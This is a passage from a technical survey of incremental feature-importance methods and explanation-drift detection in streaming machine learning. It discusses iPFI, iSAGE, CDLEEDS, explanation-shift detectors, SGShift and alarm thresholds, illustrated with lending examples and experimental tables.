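The weight $\alpha$ determines how quickly the estimate forgets. To translate it into a window of the last $N$ cases, one can set the average age of the evidence equal in both. This is $(N-1)/2$ cases in the window and $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ in the running estimate, which gives

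$$\alpha = \frac{2}{N+1}$$

With this choice, the variance of the running estimate is $\sigma^2/N$, the same as for a plain average of $N$ independent values. But the running estimate has no sharp cut-off, and about 14% of its weight lies on cases older than the most recent $N$.

The table compares the two values that Fumagalli and colleagues suggest as the ends of a reasonable range. The lower half gives an example in which $\sigma$ is 0.5 and a feature's true importance suddenly changes by 0.1. "Typical error" there means the root-mean-square error.

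| | $\alpha = 0.01$ | $\alpha = 0.001$ |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent window | 199 cases | 1,999 cases |
| Half of an old value is gone after | 69 cases | 693 cases |
| 95% of an old value is gone after | 299 cases | 2,995 cases |
| Standard deviation, relative to one value of $\lambda$ | 7% | 2% |
| Typical error before the change | 0.035 | 0.011 |
| Typical error 100 cases after it | 0.051 | 0.091 |
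| Typical error 1,000 cases after it | 0.035 | 0.038 |
| Typical error 3,000 cases after it | 0.035 | 0.012 |

In this example, the slower setting becomes more accurate about 1,100 cases after the change. If the importance changes every few hundred cases, an $\alpha$ of 0.01 is better, and if it changes every ten thousand, 0.001 is better. Nobody knows the interval in advance, so no value of $\alpha$ is right for every stream. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, a 2026 study of methods that look for drift, describes the same dilemma for windows, where large ones may miss rapid drift and small ones may not capture gradual change.

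Experiments by Fumagalli and colleagues confirm the pattern. They used Agrawal, which generates artificial loan applications and has ten rules for granting a loan. They trained an adaptive random forest, which is an ensemble of decision trees that learns case by case, on this stream. Partway through the 20,000 cases, they switched to another rule. They also recomputed permutation importance at fixed intervals. The error below is the summed difference between this importance and iPFI, after both are rescaled to between 0 and 1. All rows use a reservoir that favours recent cases.

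| Rule changes after | $\alpha$ | Median error before | Median error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 cases | 0.001 | 0.116 | 0.063 |
| 5,000 cases | 0.01 | 0.187 | 0.069 |
| 10,000 cases | 0.001 | 0.059 | 0.074 |
| 10,000 cases | 0.01 | 0.166 | 0.070 |
| 15,000 cases | 0.001 | 0.061 | 0.246 |
| 15,000 cases | 0.01 | 0.128 | 0.077 |

Before the change, the slower setting was more accurate every time. After the late change, its error was three times that of the faster setting. Only 5,000 cases remained by then, and the slower estimate needs about 3,000 to discard the old values.

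The choice of $\alpha$ depends on how quickly cases arrive, because old values lose weight with each new case, however much time passes between cases. At $\alpha = 0.001$, an old value loses half its weight in about five weeks for a lender that learns 20 loan outcomes a day, but may do so in less than a second on a busy computer network. Neighbouring cases in a stream are also often alike, which makes the estimate noisier than the table suggests. If successive values of $\lambda$ have a correlation of 0.5, and this halves with each further step, the standard deviation of the estimate at $\alpha = 0.01$ is 12% of the standard deviation of a single value, instead of 7%.

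### Which reference cases to keep

The replacement values in iPFI come from the reservoir, and under drift it matters how old they are. The operator has three options.

A fixed reservoir never changes. It keeps the comparison group constant, but it goes out of date as soon as the population shifts.

Uniform sampling gives every past case the same chance of being in the reservoir, so new cases enter less often as the stream grows. If the population changes after 20,000 cases, 95% of the reservoir still predates the change 1,000 cases later, and 44% still does 25,000 cases later.

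Geometric sampling adds every new case to the reservoir, replacing a randomly chosen old one. In a reservoir of $L$ cases, a stored case remains after $k$ steps with probability $(1-1/L)^k$, so old cases lose influence at the same rate as in a running estimate with $\alpha = 1/L$. With $L = 100$, half of the old cases are gone after 69 steps and 95% after about 300.

Fumagalli and colleagues compared uniform and geometric sampling on elec2, a stream of 45,312 records from the New South Wales electricity market used to predict whether the price will rise or fall. After 20,000 records, they swapped the values of the most important feature with those of a randomly chosen one. The adaptive random forest learned the new arrangement. Uniform sampling, however, kept inserting values from before the swap, when each of the two features held a different quantity, so it tested the model on combinations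 that no longer occurred. The table gives the median error after each change for $\alpha = 0.001$.

| Stream and change | Uniform | Geometric |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity, sudden swap of features | 0.353 | 0.037 |
| Electricity, gradual swap of features | 0.321 | 0.037 |
| Agrawal, swap of features | 0.087 | 0.047 |
| Agrawal, new rule after 10,000 cases, same inputs | 0.072 | 0.074 |

Before the sudden swap, the two methods had almost the same error on the electricity data (0.041 and 0.037). The last row, which repeats the switch of rules from the previous table, shows that the age of the reference cases hardly matters when only the relation between inputs and outcome changes. Swapping two columns is an extreme form of drift, so the electricity result probably overstates the damage from ordinary shifts, but it does show that an old reservoir can make the estimate inaccurate even when the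 model has adapted well.

A drawback of geometric sampling is that a feature's importance can change even when the model does not. If applicants' debts become similar, swapping them between applicants changes the predictions less, so the importance of debt falls. To see changes in the model alone, an operator has to keep both the reservoir and the test cases fixed.

### How iSAGE divides the loss

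iPFI replaces one feature at a time, so like a deletion test it underrates features that duplicate each other, such as annual salary and monthly pay. SAGE, which Covert, Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2020, avoids this by applying Shapley's rule to the model's loss. It divides up the improvement that the model achieves over always predicting the average, so duplicated features share the credit.

Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2023), in *iSAGE*, turn this into a running estimate. For each new case, iSAGE takes these steps:

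1. Update a running average of the model's predictions, and compute the loss of this average on the new case. This is the loss without any features.
2. Put the features in a random order and reveal them one at a time. After each one, fill the features that are still hidden with values from $m$ reference cases, average the model's $m$ predictions, and compute the loss again.
3. Credit the drop in loss, $\Delta_t$, to the feature just revealed.
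4. Mix each feature's credit into its running estimate, $\hat\phi_t = (1-\alpha)\,\hat\phi_{t-1} + \alpha\,\Delta_t$, and update the reservoir.

Suppose the average prediction is 0.2 and the borrower defaults, so the absolute error without features is 0.8. Revealing missed payments raises the prediction to 0.5 and cuts the error to 0.5, for a credit of 0.3. Revealing debt then raises the prediction to 0.7 and cuts the error to 0.3, for a credit of 0.2. The credits add up to the total improvement of 0.5. Because they add up to the total improvement at every step, the running estimates add up to the recent average improvement in loss. As with local accuracy in SHAP, the credits can have the correct sum and still be divided wrongly among the features. With $d$ features, iSAGE needs about $m \times d$ model evaluations per case, while iPFI needs $d + 1$.

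The theorems for iSAGE are narrower than those for iPFI. All three assume a fixed model, a stable population and reference cases from exactly the right distribution. The estimate is then right on average in the long run, and its variance is at most $\sigma^2\alpha/(2-\alpha)$, where $\sigma$ is here the standard deviation of one credit. The third theorem compares iSAGE with ordinary SAGE on $t$ cases, using $\alpha = 1/t$. It covers only differences larger than $(1-\alpha)^{t-t_0+1}$, where $t_0$ is the starting time. For a long stream, this threshold is about 0.37. On a problem with two equally common classes, even a perfect model improves cross-entropy, the usual loss, by only 0.69 in total, so the theorem does not rule out large errors for single features. In experiments with fixed models, iSAGE agreed with SAGE on average but varied more.

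### Removing a feature with or without its relatives

In step 2, the operator has to decide how to fill in the hidden features. Interventional removal, which the common version of SHAP also uses, draws their values from the whole reservoir, regardless of the features already revealed. Observational removal draws values that fit them:

$$f^{\text{obs}}(x,S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\text{rest}}) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

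Here $S$ is the set of revealed features. Without the condition after the bar, the formula gives the interventional version. If a revealed salary is high, interventional removal may combine it with someone else's low monthly pay, while observational removal draws monthly pay from people with similar salaries.

To do this on a stream, Muschalik and colleagues train one small decision tree per feature to predict that feature from the others, and each tree adapts to drift. iSAGE follows the new case down the tree to a leaf and draws a value from that leaf's own reservoir. Where the tree splits on another hidden feature, iSAGE picks a branch at random, in proportion to the number of past cases that took it. Because iSAGE fills in each hidden feature separately, the values it fills in can still be inconsistent with each other.

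The choice between interventional and observational iSAGE can change how important a feature appears. In one Agrawal stream, the rule for granting a loan depends only on age and salary, but commission is zero whenever salary exceeds 75,000. The adaptive random forest had also learned to use commission. Interventional iSAGE gave commission clear importance, whereas observational iSAGE gave it almost none because salary already contains the relevant information.

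The interventional result is more faithful here for an operator who wants to know which inputs the model uses. Observational removal can also credit a feature that the model ignores, if that feature helps predict one that the model uses. Observational importance can change when the relation between two features drifts, even if the model stays the same. But interventional removal tests the model on combinations of feature values that no real person could have. Muschalik and colleagues leave the choice between the two methods to the user.

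### A hidden change in the electricity data

The electricity stream also contains a natural change. The feature vicprice, the price in the neighbouring state of Victoria, is zero for roughly the first 20,000 records and contains actual prices afterwards. Muschalik and colleagues trained an adaptive random forest on the stream and ran iSAGE and iPFI alongside it. Both methods showed that the model's reliance on its features changed when the Victorian prices arrived, which would not have been visible in a plot of the model's performance alone.

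Counting the feature's non-zero values would have shown that the feature had changed, but not whether the model had begun to use it. The experiment has no correct importance values to compare against, so it shows that the methods detect a large change but not how accurately they measure it.

### Comparison with sliding windows

The obvious alternative to a running estimate is to store the last $w$ cases and recompute SAGE on them with the current model. Muschalik and colleagues call this sliding-window SAGE. To compare it with iSAGE, they needed a stream on which the correct importance is known at every moment, which is impractical for a model that changes with every case. They therefore built one from frozen models:

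1. They trained six adaptive random forests, each on 20,000 cases from a different Agrawal rule, and then stopped the training.
2. They computed ordinary SAGE values for each forest on data from its own rule and treated these as the truth.
3. They produced a stream that switches at random from one rule to another. At each switch, the matching forest also replaces the previous one.

For a window of $w$ cases, iSAGE used $\alpha = 2/(w+1)$. The table shows the mean squared error over 20 streams for $w = 1{,}000$.

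| Average cases between switches | iSAGE | Sliding window, same computation | Sliding window, 20 times the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.038 | 0.462 | 0.420 |
| 5,000 | 0.027 | 0.399 | 0.320 |
| 10,000 | 0.013 | 0.080 | 0.078 |

iSAGE's error was between 6 and 15 times smaller, and recomputing the window more often hardly helped. Squaring gives great weight to the worst moments, however. With switches every 5,000 cases on average, the mean absolute error was 0.225 for iSAGE and 0.361 for the window with 20 times the computation, a much smaller gap. The results also varied widely between streams. For the cheaper window in the same setting, the standard deviation of the squared error was 0.792, twice its mean.

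The large errors arise because, just after a switch, the window method applies the new forest to cases that follow the old rule. The forest gets many of these cases wrong, and the importance values reflect that poor performance. iSAGE avoids this problem because it evaluates each case with the model in use when the case arrives.

The experiment always replaces the model and the population together, which is the worst situation for a sliding window. If a lender retrains its model while the applicants stay the same, the stored cases remain valid. The window then describes the new model at once, while iSAGE with $\alpha = 0.001$ needs about 3,000 new cases for the old model's influence to fade. Even here, the window sometimes reached the correct values sooner after a switch because it drops old cases completely. All the forests were frozen, so the table does not show how well either method tracks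 a model that learns continuously.

### During a transition

After a sudden change, the running estimate moves smoothly from the old importance values to the new ones. The values in between may not describe any model that ever existed. Suppose a lender replaces its model, and the importance of three features changes as follows:

| | Debt | Income | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0 |
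| New model | 0 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Running estimate halfway | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

Halfway through the transition, income ranks first, although it ranks second in both models. With $\alpha = 0.01$, this false ranking lasts from the 51st to the 91st case after the replacement. With $\alpha = 0.001$, it lasts from the 511th to the 915th, or about three weeks for a lender with 20 outcomes a day. The estimate changes little from day to day, so a stability score would not reveal the problem.

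A model that learns case by case may change gradually, so a gradual change in feature importance can be real. But the estimate lags behind the model, and its smoothness does not indicate how quickly the model changed.

When the operator knows the date on which a model is replaced, they should stop the old estimate and start a new one for the new model. Recent cases with known outcomes can supply its first values if the population has not changed. The operator should mark the importance values as provisional until enough cases are available. When the change comes without notice, it helps to run a fast-updating and a slow-updating estimate side by side. A gap between them larger than their noise suggests a change, but detecting one reliably requires a proper statistical test.

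### Later work

*Closed-Form Predicate-Level Shapley Attribution for Sliding-Window Aggregates* (August 2026) still cites iPFI and iSAGE as the methods for incremental feature importance. It also describes DeltaSHAP (2025), which explains changes in a model's predictions over time, for instance in patient monitoring. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) calls the incremental methods preliminary and criticises existing evaluation measures for assessing explanations only at single points in time. Such measures would miss the false ranking in the lending example, which appears only during the transition.

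Both iPFI and iSAGE keep $\alpha$ fixed. *OLC-WA* (2025) presents a classifier that raises its own smoothing factor when it detects abrupt drift, to adapt faster, and lowers it when the drift is mild, to stay stable. Applying this to explanations would need some care, because a detector that monitors only the model's performance could have missed the change in the electricity data. A false alarm could also produce an apparent change in importance by itself, because raising $\alpha$ from 0.001 to 0.01 roughly triples the noise.

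Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Features Adaptation in Networking*, use drift detection to save computation instead. Their method, DAFI, compares each batch of training data with the previous one. If a statistical test finds drift, DAFI computes SHAP values, and otherwise it uses mean decrease in impurity, a cheap measure that comes from the splits inside the trees. On data from a mobile network, where the task was to recognise attacks, they took SHAP as the correct answer:

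| Method | Run time | Same top features | Same top features in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1,488 s | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DAFI | 674 s | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Mean decrease in impurity | 9 s | 0.27 | 0.09 |

DAFI agrees perfectly with SHAP whenever it uses SHAP, so it is certain to improve somewhat on the faster measure. Judging by the run times, it used SHAP for about 45% of the explanations. Choosing SHAP at random that often would give agreement of about 0.60 on the top features and 0.50 on their order, which is better than DAFI's result. This estimate is rough because SHAP became slower as Belkhiter and colleagues added features during the experiment, but the figures do not show that the drift test picks the right moments to use SHAP. When the test finds drift and DAFI switches methods, the importance values jump partly because the new method measures something different.

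## Telling real change from noise

An operator who explains each case once and stores the result needs to know when that explanation is out of date. Recomputing every explanation after each model update takes too much computation, and a difference between two runs may be no larger than the noise. Haug and colleagues' method CDLEEDS decides which attributions to recompute. Two other methods apply to whole populations. One tests whether explanations have changed, and the other finds the features whose relation to the outcome has changed.

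### How CDLEEDS works

Because of local accuracy, a change in the prediction minus the base value means that at least one attribution has changed. Haug and colleagues use this to look for changes without computing any attributions. Checking every past applicant after each update would still take many predictions, so CDLEEDS pools similar cases:

1. For each new case, compute the prediction minus a baseline. The baseline is the model's output for an average input, which CDLEEDS updates with a weight of 0.001 for each new case.
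2. Pass the case down a tree of groups, at each fork to the branch with the more similar centre. A group splits if one of its cases has a similarity to the centre below 0.95, on a scale from 0 to 1. The tree drops branches that no longer receive cases.
3. Add the difference from step 1 to the group's window, which holds the latest 200 values.
4. Compare the means of the older and newer halves of the window with a t-test at a significance level of 0.01.
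5. Recompute a stored attribution if the test fires in its group, or if its case has moved to a different group.

Haug and colleagues chose these settings on the Bank-Marketing data and kept them for all other datasets. They then compared CDLEEDS with recomputing the SHAP values at every step, using 100 random cases from each of four streams and a logistic regression that kept learning. The last column shows how often a fixed schedule would recompute the values for the same saving.

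| Dataset | Recalculations saved | Average deviation from true SHAP values | Timetable with the same saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census income) | 80% | 0.10 | every 5th step |
| Bank-Marketing | 96% | 0.16 | every 23rd step |
| TüEyeQ (answers in an IQ test) | 96% | 0.45 | every 25th step |
| Electricity | 56% | 0.11 | every 2nd or 3rd step |

Haug and colleagues call the deviations negligible because single attributions reached 17.5 on Adult and −24 on Electricity, but those are extreme values. An error of 0.10 matters if an applicant's two main reasons are only 0.05 apart, and the paper does not report typical gaps. It also does not test recomputing on a fixed schedule. For a logistic regression that changes a little with each case, recomputing every fifth step might have given similar deviations.

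### What the sum misses

If an update moves an applicant's attributions from (2, 1) to (1, 2), the main reason changes but their sum stays at 3, so CDLEEDS raises no alarm.

Other groups may still reveal such a change. Suppose a linear model's weights go from (2, 1) to (1, 2) and both features have a mean of zero. An applicant's sum then changes by the second feature minus the first, so the test can detect the change in groups where the two differ. But annual salary and monthly pay, on a common scale, are nearly equal for everyone. If retraining shifts weight from one to the other, the sum hardly changes in any group, and the test can miss the shift. This gap is serious because chance reallocations are most likely between such near-duplicates.

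The alarm can also fire when no stored attribution has changed. The two halves of the window contain different applicants, and if the newer ones have more debt, the mean can rise even if the model stays the same. The similarity threshold limits this effect only loosely. With the usual formula for this type of similarity, two cases can differ by 0.23 on every feature, with features scaled from 0 to 1, and still have a similarity of 0.95.

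The baseline is another source of mismatch. SHAP's base value is the average output over the reference sample, while CDLEEDS uses the output for an average input. For $f(x) = |x|$ and the inputs −1 and 1, SHAP's baseline is 1 and CDLEEDS's is 0. CDLEEDS's baseline also moves with the population, so an operator who keeps a fixed reference sample will get alarms about changes that do not affect the stored explanations.

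To catch reallocations, an operator can keep a few fixed cases from each group, recompute their full attributions on a schedule, and check whether any feature's attribution has changed by more than the noise floor.

Haug and colleagues also tested CDLEEDS as a general drift detector. Their score was the average of a detector's recall (the share of known drifts it found) and the share of its alarms that were correct. CDLEEDS scored 0.58 on average, just ahead of 0.56 for ADWIN, a well-known detector that monitors the model's errors. Neither result is strong, because a detector that raises an alarm at every step has a recall of 1 and so scores at least 0.5.

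### Comparing whole explanations

Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Shift*, compare complete attribution vectors, so a move from (2, 1) to (1, 2) counts as a change. Their detector keeps the model fixed and tests whether new cases get different explanations from old ones:

1. Compute SHAP values for cases from the original population that the model did not train on, and label them "old".
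2. Compute SHAP values for the new cases and label them "new". This step needs no outcomes.
3. Train a second classifier on half of these vectors to tell old from new.
4. Measure its AUC on the other half. The AUC is the probability that the classifier rates a random new explanation as more likely to be new than a random old one. A value of 0.5 means that it cannot tell them apart, and 1 means that it always can.

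If the classifier is a logistic regression, its coefficients also indicate which features' attributions have changed.

Mougan and colleagues first examined artificial cases, for which one can work out what a detector should find:

| Change | Each input on its own | Predictions | SHAP values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features become correlated, and the outcome depends on their product | same | not reported | different |
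| A feature that does not affect the outcome shifts | different | same | same |
| Two features swap their ranges, and the outcome is their sum | different | same | different |
| The relation to the outcome changes, but the inputs and the model do not | same | same | same |

In the first case, the correlation rose from 0 to 0.2. With 50,000 cases from each population, tests on the individual inputs gave p-values of 0.33 and 0.60, while tests on the SHAP values gave p-values below $10^{-147}$. The second case shows that the detector ignores changes irrelevant to the model, which is useful in practice.

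The third case resembles the reallocation that CDLEEDS misses. One feature ranges from 0 to 1 and the other from 1 to 2, and then they swap. Their averages change from (0.5, 1.5) to (1.5, 0.5), but the sum stays the same. This holds for a linear model, but the paper describes an experiment with gradient-boosted trees, which cannot extrapolate beyond their training ranges and would predict about 2 for every new case. The reported match between old and new predictions therefore does not fit that model.

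Mougan and colleagues trained income models on US census data from white respondents, then mixed in a growing share of people from another ethnic group. The detector's AUC rose with that share (correlation 0.98). A standard test on the raw inputs had a correlation of 0.99, so explanations gave no advantage in detecting this shift. In another experiment, they trained a model on Californian data from 2014 and applied it to data from 2018. The detector found the smallest change in California and the largest in Puerto Rico, mainly in the attribution for place of birth.

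The choice of the second classifier affects the result. For the same gradient-boosted model and the same kind of shift, the AUC was 0.605 with a logistic regression and 0.546 with a decision tree. An AUC near 0.5 can therefore mean either that the explanations have not changed or that the classifier is too weak to detect a change.

The last row of the table shows the method's main limitation, which Mougan and colleagues acknowledge. If interest rates rise but the applicants and the model stay the same, the SHAP values also stay the same, so the detector detects no change even as the predictions become wrong. It can detect concept drift only after someone trains a second model on new outcomes and compares the two models' explanations.

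Explanations can also look stable under covariate shift. Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, added noise to the inputs of tree-based models and found that the top features by average absolute SHAP value could stay the same while performance fell. False positives rose sharply for some protected groups. SHAP values can change in size without changing the ranking, so comparing the full SHAP vectors might have revealed a change.

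Zafar and colleagues therefore combine several signals: the overlap and order of the top features, a drift test on the inputs, and an estimate of performance from the model's own confidence. They recommend an audit if any signal gives an alarm. But four independent signals that each give a false alarm in 5% of checks would together trigger an audit in 19% of checks without drift. The performance estimate also requires accurate probabilities, and concept drift can make them inaccurate without changing the model's confidence.

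A change in explanations is therefore poor evidence that performance has dropped. *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?* (2026) reviews earlier work that uses attributions to warn of model failure on tabular data, and notes that none of it tests whether the warning comes before the failure.

### Finding the features behind a loss in performance

With outcomes from the new population, an operator can look for concept drift directly. Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2025), in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, present SGShift, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. It keeps the old model $f$ and fits the smallest correction that makes it work on the new data:

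$$\text{new prediction} = f(x) + \sum_j \delta_j x_j$$

For a yes-or-no outcome, both sides are log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$ for a probability $p$. SGShift chooses the corrections $\delta_j$ to minimise the prediction error plus a penalty $\lambda \sum_j |\delta_j|$. The penalty sets most of the corrections to exactly zero, and SGShift attributes the lost performance to the features whose corrections are not zero.

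Suppose the lender's model has weights of 0.6 for debt and 0.4 for missed payments on this scale. After interest rates rise, the correct weight for debt becomes 0.9. With enough data and a small penalty, SGShift finds corrections close to (0.3, 0), showing that debt's relationship to the outcome has changed. If applicants only have more debt than before and the old model is still correct, the corrections stay near zero.

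A model's existing errors can look like concept drift when the population moves to a region where the model was always inaccurate. A variant called SGShift-A therefore fits one correction that both populations share and a second for the new population alone. Another variant, SGShift-K, adds an artificial copy of each feature, called a knockoff. The copies have the same correlations as the originals but contain no further information about the outcome. SGShift-K selects a feature only if its correction clearly exceeds that of its copy, which limits the expected share of false discoveries.

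Lyu and colleagues tested the methods on three medical datasets in which they had changed the effect of randomly chosen features. The AUC in the table is the probability that a changed feature ranks above an unchanged one. The method labeled "SHAP" trains separate models on the old and new data and ranks the features by the difference in their SHAP values. For all figures, the tested model was of a different type from the one that generated the outcomes.

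| Data and number of changed features | SHAP | SGShift | SGShift-K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes readmissions, few | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| COVID-19 admissions, few | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Hospital costs, few | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Diabetes readmissions, most | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| COVID-19 admissions, most | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| Hospital costs, most | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.92 |

SHAP has a disadvantage in this comparison because the errors of two separately trained models add up in the difference. The test also suits SGShift because Lyu and colleagues created the changes on the same scale that SGShift uses to fit its corrections. SGShift-K still remained ahead when they changed feature interactions that its correction did not include.

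A method that ranks changed features well can still miss many of them once it has to limit false discoveries. With formal control of false discoveries and few changed features, SGShift-K found 91% of the changed features in the hospital-cost data, 74% in the COVID-19 data and only 21% in the diabetes data. When SGShift-K returns a short list, features not on it may therefore also have changed.

On the original outcomes, SGShift recovered 90% of the lost performance with corrections to fewer than a third of the features. Reweighting the old data to match the new population recovered at most 15%, which suggests that covariate shift alone did not cause the loss. Only the COVID-19 comparison is between two periods, before and after the Omicron variant became common. The highest-ranked feature there was respiratory failure. Its association with hospital admission had weakened, which fits the medical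 evidence that Omicron affected the lungs less.

The correction improves prediction but does not show what caused the change. If annual salary and monthly pay carry nearly the same information, the penalty may select one of them even when employers have changed only how they report the other.

The three methods react to different events at the lender:

| Event | CDLEEDS | Explanation shift detector | SGShift |
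|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants have more debt, and the model stays the same | may fire | should fire | should find nothing if the model is correct |
| Retraining moves weight from salary to monthly pay | unlikely to fire | can fire if both models explain the same cases | should find nothing |
| Interest rates rise, and the model stays the same | cannot detect it | cannot detect it | can identify debt once outcomes are known |

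### False alarms from many tests

A lender that monitors 200 groups with independent tests at a level of 0.01 should expect $200 \times 0.01 = 2$ false alarms per round when nothing has changed. The chance of at least one is $1 - 0.99^{200}$, or 87%. With one round a day, the lender should expect 730 false alarms a year.

The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. When Haug and colleagues combine the groups into a test for global drift, they use a milder correction that multiplies the level by $(N+1)/(2N)$ for $N$ tests, which roughly halves it when $N$ is large. The table shows both corrections applied to the 200 separate tests. The last column gives the smallest difference between the two halves of a 200-case window that triggers an alarm, in standard deviations of a single value.

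| Level for each test | Expected false alarms | Chance of at least one | Difference needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2 | 87% | 0.37 |
| 0.005 (milder correction) | 1 | 63% | 0.40 |
| 0.00005 (Bonferroni) | 0.01 | 1% | 0.59 |

The right significance level depends on what an alarm triggers. In CDLEEDS, a false alarm only causes an unnecessary recalculation, whereas a missed change leaves a wrong explanation in use, so a level of 0.01 without correction is reasonable. If an engineer has to respond to each alarm, two false alarms a day will soon lead people to ignore all of them.

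These figures assume that successive cases are independent. If neighbouring values in a group have a correlation of 0.5 that halves with each further step, a t-test at a nominal level of 0.01 gives a false alarm about 13% of the time. The lender would then get about 27 false alarms per round instead of two. Operators should count alarms on a past period without known changes before relying on the nominal level.

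### Testing again and again

Correcting for the number of groups does not account for repeating the tests over time. Farran (2026) points out in *When Your Model Stops Working* that an ordinary test repeated indefinitely will eventually raise a false alarm, even if the model is stable. *Who Drifted* (2026) measured this for systems in which one language model grades another's answers. A test at the 0.05 level, repeated with every new observation, raised a false alarm on 75% of streams without drift.

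Anytime-valid tests allow an operator to check for change after every case. They work like a bet against the claim that nothing has changed. For example, a monitor could start with a stake of 1 and multiply it by 1.2 whenever a new value is above the old median and by 0.8 whenever it is below. If nothing has changed, both are equally likely, so the expected stake stays at 1. By Ville's inequality, which *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes as the basis for such monitoring, the stake then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so an alarm set at 20 has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the entire life of the system.

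If a change puts 70% of new values above the old median, the stake typically reaches the threshold of 20 after about 49 cases. A Bonferroni correction for 200 groups raises the threshold to 4,000, which the stake typically reaches after about 137 cases.

However, the stake shrinks during stable periods. After 1,000 stable cases, it is so small that detecting the same change would take about 390 cases. Regularly starting new tests avoids this, but the monitor can then guarantee only a minimum average time between false alarms. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) proposes a monthly monitor for credit models that, at a level of 0.05, runs for an average of at least 20 months before a false alarm. A bank with 200 loan portfolios could still get up to ten false alarms a month on average.

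### Window length and alarm thresholds

A longer window detects smaller changes but takes longer to fill with new cases. The table shows this for a t-test at the 0.01 significance level in a group that receives one case a day.

| Window | Difference needed, in standard deviations | Time until the newer half contains only new cases |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cases | 0.76 | 25 days |
| 200 cases | 0.37 | 100 days |
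| 800 cases | 0.18 | 400 days |

After a sudden change, the contrast between the two halves is greatest at the time in the last column. It then shrinks, and disappears once the change is older than the whole window. A test that hasn't detected the change by then never will, which is another reason to recompute a few fixed cases on a schedule.

The explanation shift detector's AUC threshold should depend on the number of cases. With 100 old and 100 new explanations in the test half, a useless classifier's AUC has a standard error of about 0.04, so a value of 0.56 is weak evidence of a shift. With 10,000 of each, the standard error is 0.004. An AUC of 0.51 is then statistically significant, although the difference may be too small for any user to notice.

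Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, shows the effect of batch size in a simulation of 30 days without drift. A similar classifier, trained on the inputs instead of the explanations, raised an alarm whenever its AUC reached 0.6. It gave false alarms on an average of 3 days with 50 cases a day and 0.4 days with 200. At its standard threshold, the population stability index, a measure common in credit scoring, gave false alarms on all 30 days with 50 cases and on 1.6 days with 200. Singh also concludes that the Bonferroni correction reduced false alarms, but the detailed results list identical counts with and without it.

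A safer way to set the threshold is to shuffle the labels "old" and "new" many times, retrain the classifier each time and take the 99th percentile of the resulting AUCs. The operator should also decide how large a change must be to matter, for example a new leading reason for at least 5% of applicants.

### Waiting for outcomes

The lender can run CDLEEDS and the explanation shift detector on the day an application arrives, but it can run SGShift only once it knows loan outcomes. In the hospital-cost data, SGShift-K found more than half of the changed features with 100 labelled cases and more than 85% with 500, when it was allowed to wrongly select 5% of the unchanged features. A lender that learns 20 outcomes a day would collect 500 in 25 days, but if a default takes up to a year to appear, those outcomes would be for loans made up to a year earlier.

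Using only the first outcomes to arrive would create a false signal. A loan can default in its second month, but the lender only knows that a loan has been repaid at the end of its term. The earliest outcomes are therefore nearly all defaults, and SGShift would wrongly indicate a large deterioration. The lender can avoid this by using the same early measure for old and new loans, such as a missed payment within the first 90 days. This measure is available sooner, but it only covers early arrears, which may have different causes from later defaults.

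### After an alarm

An automatic response to drift can do more harm than the drift itself. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) tested anytime-valid alarms on real forecasts and found that the response the alarms triggered caused the damage. The measured benefit came from a robust way of updating the model, which had no anytime-valid guarantee. Replacing the detector would not have solved the problem, because another type of anytime-valid detector raised an alarm in all 135 runs on the same data, at every threshold tested.

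The response should therefore start with steps that do little harm if the alarm is false:

1. Recompute the affected explanations with the current model and the old reference sample. If the differences lie within the noise floor, keep the old explanations and record a false alarm.
2. Check for a new model version, a new reference sample or a fault in the data, such as a salary field that has switched from annual to monthly amounts. The operator should repair a data fault before considering any change to the model.
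3. If the inputs have changed but the model has not, check the model's performance as soon as outcomes are available. Until then, have people review cases that are unlike the training data.
4. If the outcomes show a loss in performance, use SGShift to find out which features may have caused it, and confirm the result on a later batch before retraining.

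## Retraining a model without needless changes in its explanations

Retraining after concept drift should change a model's explanations, because the relation between inputs and outcome has changed. But retraining often changes them even when the population has stayed the same. A lender can prevent some of these needless changes by accepting lower accuracy, a delay, or an explanation that fits the model in use less well.

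### Equally accurate models, different reasons

Many different models can fit the same data almost equally well. Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect in 2001. The Rashomon set contains all models that perform nearly as well as the best one. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites evidence that such models can make conflicting predictions for the same person, especially near a decision boundary.

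Two models can also make the same decision on different grounds. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) calls this decision-basis multiplicity and looks for it by comparing the attributions of models that predict the same class. Differing attributions are evidence of it but do not prove that the models use different mechanisms. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) examines models whose predictions agree and traces the differences in their explanations to the type of model.

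Models of the same type can also disagree. Suppose a lender fits a linear risk score to 1,000 loans, using low annual salary and low monthly pay. Both features have a standard deviation of one, and their correlation is 0.95. The true weights are 0.35 for salary and 0.25 for pay, and the outcome has random noise with a standard deviation of one. Across samples, the sum of the two estimated weights has a standard deviation of 0.03, while their difference has a standard deviation of 0.20. Pay gets the larger weight in 31% of samples, so two models trained on separate samples of the same population disagree 43% of the time about which feature matters more. Their average squared error is only about 0.2% above the minimum.

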